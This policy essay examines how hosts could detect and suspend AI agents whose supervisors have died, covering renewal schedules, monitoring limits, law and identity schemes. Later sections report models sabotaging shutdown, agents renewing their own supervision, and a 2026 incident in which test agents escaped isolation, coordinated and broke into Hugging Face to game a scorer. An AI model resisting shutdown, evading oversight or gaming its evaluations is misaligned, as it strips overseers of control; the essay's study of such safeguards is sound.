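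The chip proposals supply the principle but wouldn't require hosts to check on their customers. They are meant to control who uses chips and how much computing those chips do, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the most distinctive advantages of such controls in international governance. The host would usually be the one licensed, so its chips could remain fully licensed while running many agents whose owners had died.

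*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes building an automatic stop into an AI's goals. The AI's main goal would be to get itself shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal. It would run in a deliberately weak sandbox with an off button just outside, and a much stronger sandbox would surround both. A modest system couldn't reach the button and would do its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would break out of the weak sandbox and switch itself off.

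Capability triggers the shutdown in that scheme, so the letting firm's agent would keep collecting rents after its owners died. But two of Conitzer's worries also apply to renewal. People might come to depend on a system that then suddenly stops. They might also respond to a shutdown by restarting the system and making the button harder to reach, which would defeat the purpose. A host would make the same mistake if it lengthened its renewal interval every time customers complained.

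The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is closer to the letting firm's case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. The agent carries a digital credential that shows on whose authority it acts, what it may do and for how long. Banks, suppliers and government departments check the credential before they deal with the agent. Its authority can end when an underlying contract expires, legal status changes or the responsible person withdraws it, among other triggers. A supplier that hasn't heard of the withdrawal will still refuse the agent once the credential expires, so the credential's lifetime limits how long the agent can go on dealing. The paper applies this to an agent that lodges a claim with a government department after its deployer has dissolved. The department would refuse to deal with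 the agent because it has no valid credential.

AULA works mainly through the organizations an agent deals with. If the letting firm's credential lapsed, the bank would refuse the agent's payments, but the program would keep running at 12 dollars a day unless the host suspended it. But an agent can't escape AULA by moving to a server abroad, because the bank would still refuse its payments. The design needs wide participation, since a plumber who takes bookings by ordinary email doesn't check credentials. It is also untested, and Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure how much its safeguards reduce unlawful acts.

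The idea that hosts should be required to suspend an agent when its customer stops confirming supervision is therefore an inference from work on other problems. Commercial platforms already have some of the mechanisms this would need.

### What managed platforms do now

AWS puts time limits on AgentCore, its agent platform. By default, it ends a session after 15 minutes without activity and retires the machine running a session after 8 hours. In August 2026 it added machines for longer jobs, with sessions of up to 14 days that customers can stop and restart (Tarre, 2026, *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*). These limits don't require a person to confirm anything. A session can outlast its machine by moving to a new one, and a tenant's message could start another session at any time.

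Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service gives agents identities for logging in to other systems, and Microsoft requires each identity to have at least one sponsor, which can be a person or a group. The sponsor is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether to renew, extend or remove the agent. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a summary from Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, notes that sponsors can disable an agent but only a technical owner or an administrator can switch it back on. This arrangement is sensible for renewal too, because restarting an agent by mistake can be worse than leaving it off for another day.

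Microsoft already uses renewal for agents' permissions. Its *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* recommends giving agents access that expires. The sponsor receives a notice as the expiry date approaches, then either extends the access or lets it lapse.

When a customer asked in May 2026 about a policy for periodically reconfirming agents, Microsoft (2026) replied that organizations handled such reviews manually and that it planned to automate more of them. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* lists a preview feature that lets administrators require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with grace periods and penalties for agents that don't meet these requirements. Another preview policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. It would never affect the letting firm's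 agent, which is active every day.

Automatically replacing a departed supervisor doesn't ensure that anyone is supervising the agent. When an agent's sponsor leaves an organization, Microsoft Entra makes the sponsor's manager responsible. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless the organization has set up notifications, nobody is told about the transfer. The agent keeps its permissions, and "no human actively knows they are now responsible". A host that accepted such a transfer as proof of supervision would have an up-to-date record for an agent that nobody was supervising.

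These tools also depend on the customer still existing, because an administrator at the customer's organization has to switch them on. The letting firm's owners had no manager to inherit the agent and no administrator. Microsoft itself would have to apply a reconfirmation policy to its customers to catch the agent. It would also have to stop the program, since disabling an identity prevents an agent from logging in with it but doesn't necessarily halt the software.

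### A renewal procedure

A host could combine these parts into a full procedure. The timetable below is an invented example that assumes renewal every 90 days and a grace period of 14 days.

| Stage | Days since last renewal | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 0 | Checks the supervisor's identity, records a backup contact, and asks what the agent may do if nobody renews |
| Reminders | 76, 83 and 89 | Contacts the supervisor in at least two ways, such as email and text message |
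| Missed renewal | 90 | Tells the supervisor and the backup contact when suspension will follow |
| Restricted permissions | 97 | Limits the agent to the actions chosen at registration |
| Suspension | 104 | Stops the agent and saves a copy of its files, memory and logs |
| Retention | 104 to 469 | Keeps the copy for a year, for the supervisor, an executor or a liquidator to claim |
| Deletion | 469 | Deletes the copy after a final notice |

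The customer should choose the restricted permissions, because a host doesn't know which parts of a job are safe to leave undone. The letting firm's owners, for example, might have let the agent confirm existing repairs and give tenants an emergency plumber's number, but not book new work or move money. The host would then be following the owners' instructions. This stage needs a managed platform, because a host that can't see inside a bare server would have to go straight from full operation to suspension.

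Hosts would wait a year after suspending an agent before deleting it, because heirs and liquidators are slow to act. Microsoft's inactivity policy leaves the same 365 days between disabling an identity and deleting it. An executor could take the rent records from the saved copy without restarting the agent. Paying an overdue cloud bill can restart an agent by accident, but here a restart would require a new registration by someone who knew what they were taking on. A small deposit at the start could pay for the storage.

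The procedure suits managed platforms better than ordinary server rental, because a platform knows which of its customers run agents and a server host often doesn't. The host would have to trust customers to declare their agents or require renewals for every server, including many that only host ordinary websites. The careless owners who are most likely to leave an agent behind are probably also the least likely to declare one.

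Competition is another obstacle. A host could add a renewal requirement to its terms in about a month, but if it acted alone, customers who disliked the reminders could move to a rival. Supporters therefore have good reason to want a law or an industry standard, though hosts could start with new accounts and agents that can spend money.

### How often to ask

Suppose a host asks for renewal every *I* days and allows *G* days of grace. If the owners are equally likely to die at any point between two renewals, an average of *I*/2 days will remain until the next one. The orphaned agent therefore runs for an average of:

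***I*/2 + *G* days**

It never runs for longer than *I* + *G* days, provided that nobody renews in the owners' place.

Shorter renewal intervals catch abandoned agents sooner but also catch more living customers who forget to renew. If 2% of living customers miss a renewal, a host with 100,000 agents will have 2,000 wrongful lapses in each cycle before it sends any reminders. The table compares two intervals, each with a 14-day grace period.

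| | Renewal every 30 days | Renewal every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average time an orphaned agent runs | 29 days | 104 days |
| Longest time it runs | 44 days | 194 days |
| Wrongful lapses a year, before reminders | About 24,300 | About 4,100 |
| Wrongful suspensions a year, if reminders and grace prevent nine in ten | About 2,430 | About 410 |

If the letting firm's agent has no income, the longer interval would rarely matter, because the agent's money runs out after 50 days. Renewal matters much more if commission from three flats covers the agent's costs.

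To choose between the intervals, a host has to compare the damage from a wrongful suspension with the damage from a day of unsupervised running. Say 500 of the 100,000 agents lose their principals each year. Moving from 180 days to 30 cuts each one's unsupervised running by 75 days, or 37,500 days altogether, and causes about 2,030 more wrongful suspensions. That is about 18 fewer unsupervised days for each extra wrongful suspension, so the shorter interval is worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension does less damage than 18 days of unsupervised running.

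The same reasoning gives a best interval. Let *d* be the share of agents orphaned each year, *p* the share of living customers wrongly suspended at each renewal, and *r* the number of unsupervised days that do as much damage as one wrongful suspension. Per agent, the yearly damage is *d* × (*I*/2 + *G*) from unsupervised running plus *r* × *p* × 365/*I* from wrongful suspensions. The total is lowest when:

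***I* = √(730 × *p* × *r* ÷ *d*)**

In the example, *d* is 0.5% and *p* is 0.2% after reminders and grace periods prevent nine in ten lapses. If a wrongful suspension is as bad as 3 unsupervised days, the host should ask for renewal about every 30 days. If it is as bad as 30 unsupervised days, the best interval is about 94 days. An interval of 180 days is best only if a wrongful suspension is as bad as about 111 unsupervised days. These inputs are guesses, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. An estimate of *r* that is four times too high only doubles the interval.

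The calculation assumes *p* is the same however often people renew, which may be wrong. People who have to renew every month may get into the habit, or they may start ignoring the messages. People who renew twice a year are more likely to have changed their address since they last renewed.

An agent that can do a lot of damage unsupervised can often also do a lot of damage by stopping, so more powerful agents don't necessarily need more frequent renewal. The letting firm's agent can empty a bank account, but it also gets boilers repaired in January. A host would often do better to reduce *p*, for example by insisting on a backup contact, than to argue about the renewal interval.

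No practical renewal interval would be short enough to stop an agent that does harm quickly, such as the hobbyist's agent that ran up a $6,531 bill in a day. Such agents also need a spending cap.

### Clicking without looking

Critics can fairly predict that customers who get the same renewal message every month will press the button without checking the agent. Perez notes that vigilance declines when people monitor a process that rarely needs their intervention. Perez also cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people can't perform.

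Blycha and colleagues face the same problem when AULA refers difficult decisions to a person. Their design records the approver's name with every approval, so a careless one can be traced to the person who gave it. It can also require a second approver or narrow an agent's permissions when too many requests arrive. They accept that the design can't control how carefully a person thinks about a request.

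A reflex click still shows that a person is there, although the objection is strong against treating renewal as proof of good supervision. The letting firm's owners could have renewed for years without reading any of their agent's messages, and the procedure would still have detected their deaths. A host could ask for slightly more, such as picking out last month's spending from a list of figures. That would make some people look at what the agent had been doing, but it would also lead more people to put the task off and miss the deadline.

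Another risk is that the person who clicked gets blamed for what the agent does. Perez describes how human overseers can become a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for a system they don't really control. If a click made someone answerable for everything an agent did in the next three months, careful people would refuse to be supervisors, leaving the role to careless ones. It would be fairer if the click confirmed only that the person can be reached and can stop the agent.

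### When the agent answers for its customer

The letting firm's agent could open the reminder in the firm's mailbox and renew its own supervision. It could do this without scheming, because the owners might have told it to deal with routine notices from suppliers, and the reminder would look like one.

Some agents might renew their own supervision to avoid being stopped. Perez reports tests in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, though, resisting shutdown was among the rarer motives for misbehavior, at about 16%. Even 16% would be too high for a host that accepted renewals by email.

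Under a useful rule from Blycha and colleagues, an agent can't approve a request from an agent it created, because that would return the decision to the group the check was meant to control. Microsoft Entra similarly lets an agent request access for itself but sends the request to designated approvers. Renewal would need the same separation between agent and approver, with the supervisor using something the agent can't operate, such as a phone's fingerprint reader or a physical security key.

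Names and writing style are not enough to show that an owner has renewed supervision. Perez describes a case in which an agent deleted its own files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that wrote in a dead owner's name could fool a host in much the same way.

Stricter checks also lock out more living customers, because people lose phones and keys. If requiring a security key doubled the share of wrongful suspensions to 0.4%, the best interval in the earlier example would rise from about 94 days to 132. The stricter check may still be worthwhile, because if the letting firm's agent could renew its own supervision, it could run for as long as it could pay.

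Even if renewal requires a security key, an agent with money could pay somebody to renew. Registration would at least make that person give a verified name and accept that they could be asked to stop the agent. If they understood this and were able to stop it, the agent would have a supervisor again, although perhaps a poor one. The host would have grounds to cancel the registration if the person did nothing but renew for pay.

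### Agents meant to outlive their makers

Some people will want an agent to continue after their deaths. A writer might leave one to answer questions about an archive, or a charity's founder might leave one to award small grants. A rule that suspends every agent without a living supervisor would prevent this, even if the customer had paid for years of hosting in advance.

The law already lets people direct how their money is used after they die, but it generally puts a living person in charge. A trust has trustees, and a court can replace them if they die or resign. An agent's supervisor could have successors too. Microsoft accepts groups as sponsors and allows up to 100 sponsors for each agent identity, so one death need not leave an agent without a sponsor. The letting firm's owners could have named their accountant as a successor, who might have kept the repairs going while the heirs decided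 what to do with the flats.

A business might offer to renew the supervision of agents for a yearly fee. This would help people with no suitable friend or colleague to do it, but a clerk responsible for ten thousand agents would probably know nothing about any of them. A host or regulator could limit how many agents one person may supervise and require proof that the person can stop each one.

The case is harder when an agent's maker wants no successor. If the agent only answers questions about old letters and cannot spend money, write to strangers or change its own program, a host could reasonably accept a fixed term, paid in advance, without renewals. The argument for this exception is weaker for an agent that awards grants, because its instructions will go out of date while it is still giving away money.

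Hosts could not enforce this rule on agents that run on blockchains, because nobody controls that infrastructure. Hu and Fangting imagine such an agent behaving normally after its owner's death but gradually changing its behavior, as retraining, its own modifications and market pressure favor whatever keeps it running. A strict rule at ordinary hosts could push people who want permanent agents towards blockchains, and an executor who later found such an agent would have nobody to ask to suspend it.

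## Whether a host can tell that nobody is supervising an agent

Renewal would let a host suspend an agent without finding out whether anyone still supervises it, but without renewal someone has to find out. Lawmakers could hold a host liable for what it should have known only if its records would have clearly shown that the customer was gone. Courts and public administrators would hear of few abandoned agents unless hosts could spot and report them. The letting firm's hosts hold a lot of information about the firm, but very little of it changes when the owners die.

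### What the server host sees

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews to list what computing firms collect about their customers. Firms keep names, billing addresses, card details, and the times, devices and internet addresses of sign-ins. They record which machines a customer rents and for how long, and they measure power use and network traffic. Some also record how hard each chip is working. Customers can falsify much of the personal information but can hardly alter the billing records.

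For the letting firm's server, the records would look roughly like this:

| Record | What the server host has | What changes when the owners die |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, address and card details from sign-up | Nothing |
| Payments | 4 dollars a day from the business account | Nothing until the money runs out |
| Logins | Dates and devices for the host's control panel | They stop, if there were any |
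| Support contacts | Old emails and requests for help | Nobody replies, unless the agent does |
| Network traffic | Amounts, times and destinations | Perhaps slightly less of it |
| Resource use | Load on the processor, memory and disk | Almost nothing |

Only logins and replies clearly change when a customer is gone, but a small firm with a working server may never have had much reason to log in or write to its host.

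The server host doesn't see the agent's prompts or goals, or instructions that reach it by other routes. Suppose one of the owners used to correct a rent spreadsheet every Friday, and the agent read it from another company's storage service. The agent would have been well supervised, but the server host would have had no record of the supervision. An encrypted email from an owner would also have looked to the host much like one from a tenant about a boiler.

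The model provider receives more information, because each request contains the task and the recent messages. It could in principle notice that the owners had stopped giving instructions, but it would have to read its customers' requests and work out which senders were owners. A managed platform might do better without reading any messages, because it logs each session and could count the days since the customer last sent one. But if the firm had connected its mailbox to the same channel, every tenant's complaint would reset the count.

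### Telling AI work from other computing

A host that wants to find unsupervised agents first has to know which customers run agents. One approach is workload classification, or inferring what kind of job a machine is doing from measurements such as power use, without reading the code or data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data center, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

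Newer classifiers do better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia's chips already report, including temperature and power. It separated AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, using an external probe to measure one chip's power supply.

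Both papers address secret model training, and their results on that problem are impressive. But agents mostly need inference, as do chatbots and translation services. A classifier that recognized inference perfectly still couldn't tell a supervised agent from an unsupervised one, because the chips do the same calculations for both.

It would not find the letting firm's agent either. The firm's server has no AI chip, and the model runs on machines that the provider shares among many customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that virtualization, the software layer that divides hardware among customers, hides low-level measurements and prevents anyone from attributing computing use to a particular customer.

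Network traffic may be a better clue. The server host can see that the letting firm's machine contacts a model provider hundreds of times a day, even though it can't read the messages. That suggests the machine runs an AI program, but it doesn't show that the program is an unsupervised agent, because a shop with a chatbot on its website would produce much the same pattern.

### Encryption and confidential computing

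The large hosts have deliberately limited what they can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, reviews the protections that AWS, Microsoft and Google offer. All three encrypt stored data, and customers of AWS and Microsoft can keep the encryption keys themselves. All three also sell confidential computing, which runs a program in an isolated part of the hardware so that the host can't read the data while the program is using it.

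When a customer uses all of this, the host still has bills, logins and traffic volumes, but it can't check the contents if those records look odd.

Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use the same hardware to prove one chosen fact about a program and reveal nothing else. For an agent, it might prove to the host that somebody with a particular security key had given an instruction in the past 30 days. That use is an inference from their work, and they caution that nobody has fully validated such techniques in commercial service. The letting firm's owners would also have had to set it up while they were alive, and owners that careful would probably have named a successor too.

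### Unattended agents with supervisors

Many legitimate programs run for years without anyone logging in, such as one that backs up a dentist's files every night or one that publishes the level of a river every hour. The people responsible leave them alone because they work. An agent that does its job well will also get less attention over time, so it comes to look like an abandoned one.

An agent's owner may still be supervising it even when the account is quiet. The owner of a letting firm, for example, might only glance at the bank balance once a month while the rents keep arriving, but would step in if they stopped. This kind of supervision consists mostly of being ready to act, and a host's records show only what people have done. To find out whether anyone is ready, the host has to give them a reason to act, such as a message that needs an answer.

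A login can also make a customer seem present when they are gone. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, administrators can filter sign-in logs to show only agents or only other users. This works for agents that have their own identities. But if the letting firm's agent used an owner's password to sign in to the host's control panel, for example to check the bill, the login would look like a living customer's.

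Checking public records avoids some of these problems. A host could compare its business customers with company registers and find those that had dissolved, without opening anyone's files. It could also check customers against death records where the law allows, although matching by name and address produces mistakes. Death records would identify the letting firm's owners if they held the account in their own names and somebody had registered their deaths. If the firm was a company, the register might list it as active until it failed to file its accounts.

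### How far the law lets hosts look

A government that found these clues too weak might order hosts to look inside customers' accounts. Lu considers what the US Constitution would allow if computing firms had to monitor customers who train AI models. The article's main distinctions apply fairly directly to abandoned agents, though it doesn't discuss them.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. It doesn't apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but courts may treat a company that searches mainly to help the government as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about child abuse images, which federal law requires online companies to report when they learn of them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that this reporting duty didn't turn Google into a government agent when it scanned files, because no law compelled the scanning.

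By that reasoning, a law could probably require hosts to report customers they already know to be dead. A law that made them search prompts for signs of a missing owner would be riskier. Hosts don't appear to do this now, so they would struggle to show that they started for their own business reasons.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the kind of data. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, which it distinguished from the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat usage and payment records like dialed numbers and to protect encrypted content, but this is unsettled. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting something creates no constitutional right to privacy, partly because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. Courts also disagree about whether customers consent to a search by accepting a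 host's terms of service.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say, but courts usually accept rules that require a business to disclose plain facts. Lu thinks a demand for judgments, such as whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes, would face stricter review, and that forcing hosts to write software to defeat their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. A reporting rule would therefore be easier to defend in court if it required hosts to report the date of an account's last login, which is a plain fact, than if it required them to judge whether anybody supervises the agent.

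Lu accepts that rules confined to such facts also give regulators less information. The loss is considerable for abandoned agents. The date of the last login is easy to collect but is weak evidence of whether anyone is supervising the agent, and the messages that would reveal more have the strongest claim to protection.

There is also a practical reason for hosts not to read every customer's files. If one agent in a thousand has lost its supervisor, a host would read the files of 999 living customers for each dead one. Customers' files are also full of other people's information. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, so the letting firm's owners would have no rights under it, but any tenants it covers would keep theirs.

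### Attaching a person to an agent

A host could look up an agent's supervisor if agents carried identification. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system a unique identifier, linked to information such as past incidents and the other agents it has created. They suggest that reports to the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for the user, could serve as a backup when users rarely check on their agents. In one of their examples, an agent starts disrupting websites without its user's knowledge, and each website reports the agent's identifier to the deployer. The deployer notices several reports about the same agent, investigates and can shut it down.

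That would help with one weakness of relying on reports. If the letting firm's agent wrongly sent a tenant an eviction notice, the tenant could use an identifier on the message to find out which company to contact.

The 2024 proposal doesn't necessarily name a responsible person, however. The information it suggests starting with omits the user's identity, which it would reserve for high-stakes uses and perhaps show only to authorities. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, address this more directly with "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. In their example of a company run by agents, each agent has at least one human who can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could hold that person's name and release it only to someone with a good reason to ask.

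An identifier that links an agent to a named person has been compared to a license plate, but a car's plate remains valid after its driver dies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses the related question of when certificates about an agent should expire, since claims about its behavior may become outdated the longer it runs. An identifier would help a host find an unsupervised agent only if it included the date when the named person last confirmed their role, which would in effect require renewal.

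The 2024 proposal mostly covers AI systems that a deployer runs for its users, which leaves out agents like the letting firm's. For people who run their own agents, including on rented servers, Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. Such a service would probably be popular because it is convenient, but a website's own software can also renew its Let's Encrypt certificate without human help. An agent with the same arrangement could keep renewing its identification indefinitely after its owners died.

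Identifiers also carry security risks. Thieves could copy one and attach it to their own agent, and users could lend theirs. A public register that marked unsupervised agents would help hosts, but it would also give criminals a list of agents with access to money and nobody supervising them.

So far, the adopters have mainly been companies managing their own staff's agents. Microsoft's Entra requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, and Microsoft promotes it as a way for employers to identify orphaned agents. Employers can do this because they know who works for them, but a server host has no list of its customers' staff.

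Research projects have gone further in checking who the person is. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that ties an agent's program to an operator who has passed a biometric check. The paper's reason is that an ordinary digital key proves neither who the operator is nor that the program is unchanged. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers, to be issued only to humans with a valid ORCID, the number that identifies a researcher.

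Common standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). NIST also released a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments until 2 April on how organizations identify agents, authorize their actions and audit them (NIST, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

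### A million agents and a good test

Suppose a host runs a million agents, 1,000 of them unsupervised, and builds a test from logins, returned emails and similar records. The test catches 95% of the unsupervised agents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are invented and probably overstate the accuracy of a real test.

The test correctly flags 950 agents. It also flags 2% of 999,000 supervised agents, which is 19,980. Fewer than one flag in twenty is right, and a host that suspended every flagged agent would stop 21 supervised agents for each unsupervised one. If *b* is the share of agents that are unsupervised, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of supervised agents that it wrongly flags, then:

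**share of flags that are right = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))**

Catching more of the unsupervised agents would barely increase the share of flags that are right. Even if the test caught all 1,000, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. To make half of them right, the host would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 2% to below 0.1%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a rate of 3.06% on a question that physical measurements can answer, and that rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms here.

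A simpler test, flagging every account that has had no human login for three months, does even worse. If 60% of supervised agents go that long without a login, the host will flag 599,400 of them along with the 1,000 unsupervised agents, so about one flag in 600 will be right.

A host can greatly improve these odds by contacting the customer before suspending anything. Suppose 95% of the living customers it flags reply to the first round of messages, 80% of the rest reply to a second round by phone or post, and nobody replies for the unsupervised agents.

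| Stage | Unsupervised agents left | Supervised agents left | Share unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the test | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| No reply to the first round | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| No reply to the second round | 950 | 200 | 83% |

The test and the messages work much better together than separately. If the host skipped the test and wrote once to all million customers, and the same 95% of living customers replied, the other 49,950 would stay silent along with the 1,000 missing customers. Only 2% of the silent accounts would be unsupervised.

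The reply rate is the weakest assumption, because the test picks out customers who don't log in and whose emails bounce, and they are less likely than most to answer a message. If only 70% of them replied to the first round, 5,994 supervised agents would remain and the share of unsupervised ones would be 14%. The second round may also reach fewer people than the table assumes, since someone who has moved house and changed email address will miss both rounds.

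Agents that answer their owners' mail cause a different error. If one in five of the 950 unsupervised agents replied convincingly, the host would conclude that 190 of them were supervised and leave them running, unless it required a reply that only a person can give.

The result also depends on how common unsupervised agents are, which nobody knows. At the original 95% reply rate, if 10,000 of the million were unsupervised, they would make up 91% of the accounts still silent after the first round. If only 100 were, they would make up 9%. The same procedure could therefore be reasonably accurate at one host and usually wrong at another.

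### What hosts could publish

Hosts could settle much of this by publishing figures that identify no one. The most useful would be an estimate of how many paying accounts have no reachable customer. A host could choose 10,000 accounts at random, try every phone number and address on file, check company and death records, and report how many customers it couldn't trace, leaving the machines running meanwhile. If it found 10 unsupervised agents, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 10,000. If it sampled 100,000 accounts and found 100 such agents, the range would narrow to between 8 and 12 in 10,000.

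Hosts could also publish how often and how quickly customers reply after 90, 180 and 365 days without logging in. That would replace the 95% in the example with a measured figure. If hosts also reported how many customers came back to complain after being suspended for not replying, that would give a minimum for the number of mistaken suspensions. Heim and colleagues note that Google and Alibaba have already released data on the jobs their machines run, so there is some precedent for sharing operational records with researchers.

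Measuring how many unsupervised agents a test catches is harder, because the host needs cases in which it knows that nobody was supervising the agent. It learns of some when an executor or liquidator writes to close an account. The host could then check whether its test would have flagged the account in the months between the customer's death or dissolution and the letter. But these are all accounts that a representative found, and the test may perform differently on agents that nobody has found, like the letting firm's.

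## Whether suspension by one host ends the agent's activity

Even a host that correctly concludes that nobody supervises an agent controls only part of it. If the server host suspended the letting firm's account, the agent would probably stop for good, because nobody is left to restart it. Suspension would have much less effect on an agent that had already copied itself to other machines, and some developers deliberately build agents that no single company can switch off.

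### What carries on after a suspension

Perez says someone can halt an agent at six places. The letting firm's two hosts can most easily do so at two of them, the program's server and the model's answers. The table applies this to the firm's agent, with some invented details about how it works.

| | Only the server host suspends | Only the model provider refuses requests |
|---|---|---|
| New decisions | Stop | Stop, unless the program can call another model |
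| Fixed scripts, such as a monthly transfer of commission | Stop | Continue |
| Payments already scheduled at the bank | Go through | Go through |
| Plumbers already booked | Turn up and expect payment | Turn up and expect payment |
| Tenants' messages | Wait in the mailbox | Wait, or get an automatic acknowledgement |
| Bank and mailbox logins | Stay valid, but the program can't use them | Stay valid, and the program can still use them |

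A refusal by the model provider may not stop the agent, because many programs are set up to call a second model when the first one fails. If the owners had opened an account with another provider, the agent might resume within seconds. Even without a second model, the program could keep running after the agent stopped being useful. In the version of the case with three flats, a fixed script would still move 12 dollars of commission a day into the business account, while the server would cost 4 dollars a day. The account would gain 8 dollars a day, so the program could run indefinitely without arranging any repairs.

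The server host can do better, but only if it suspends the whole account. According to Leong, AWS normally suspends only the machines involved. Customers can set up an account to replace any server that stops, which is a common way to keep a website online. If the letting firm had done this, the host's own system would start a new server when the host stopped the old one.

After the account is suspended, mostly a few unfinished matters remain, such as scheduled payments. If the agent never scheduled payments more than 30 days ahead, the bank would send the last one within a month. A standing order could continue for longer, but the bank runs it and would have kept paying it even if the owners had never used an agent.

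### How often providers have stopped harmful systems

Perez studied what stopped AI systems in past incidents, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez set aside 80 incidents for developing the questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. Dropping 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

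Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. A system that a company withdrew only after the harm was complete counted as not stopped. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
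| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Platforms and cloud providers made 14% of the stops and intervened in under 3% of the incidents. The share for compute hosts alone may be smaller, because the category includes platforms that don't rent out computing. Perez doesn't count hosts separately. In one of the 34 cases, the provider acted even though no legal mechanism could have compelled it to.

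Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. In 340 cases, somebody had the means and didn't use it. The other 632 could have been stopped, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. On these figures, the most common problem is that the means to stop a system exists but nobody has clear authority to use it, which supports the case for giving hosts new powers or duties.

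The figures for agentic systems suggest the opposite. Of 35 such systems that lacked a possible stop, 30 lacked the technology for one. But 15 of those 30 were vehicles and 8 were robots, and suspending a server account wouldn't prevent a crash when a car has failed to detect a truck. Only six were software agents, too few to support a conclusion about programs that collect rent.

Perez reports weaknesses in the coding. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. That split also depends heavily on a decision to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.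 When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, 5 needed correcting. The labels for each system's autonomy are among the least reliable, so the figures for agentic systems need particular caution.

The database also probably omits the cases that matter most here, where a host quietly suspended an abandoned agent before it hurt anyone. The published counts show whether something interrupted a system, but not whether the system later restarted elsewhere.

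### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened too late to be included in Perez's data, but it shows in more detail what happens when different companies stop different parts of the same activity. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models by running them as agents on its own systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet.

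Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer marked their tests so they could fool it.

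The agents worked partly from a machine at a third company, the cloud host Modal Labs. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had used it without breaching Modal's own platform.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal software store offline, revokes agents' credentials and sets up a new store |
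| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest and contacts Modal to close the borrowed machine to them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
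| 19 July | Agents in other OpenAI tests break into parts of OpenAI's own systems |
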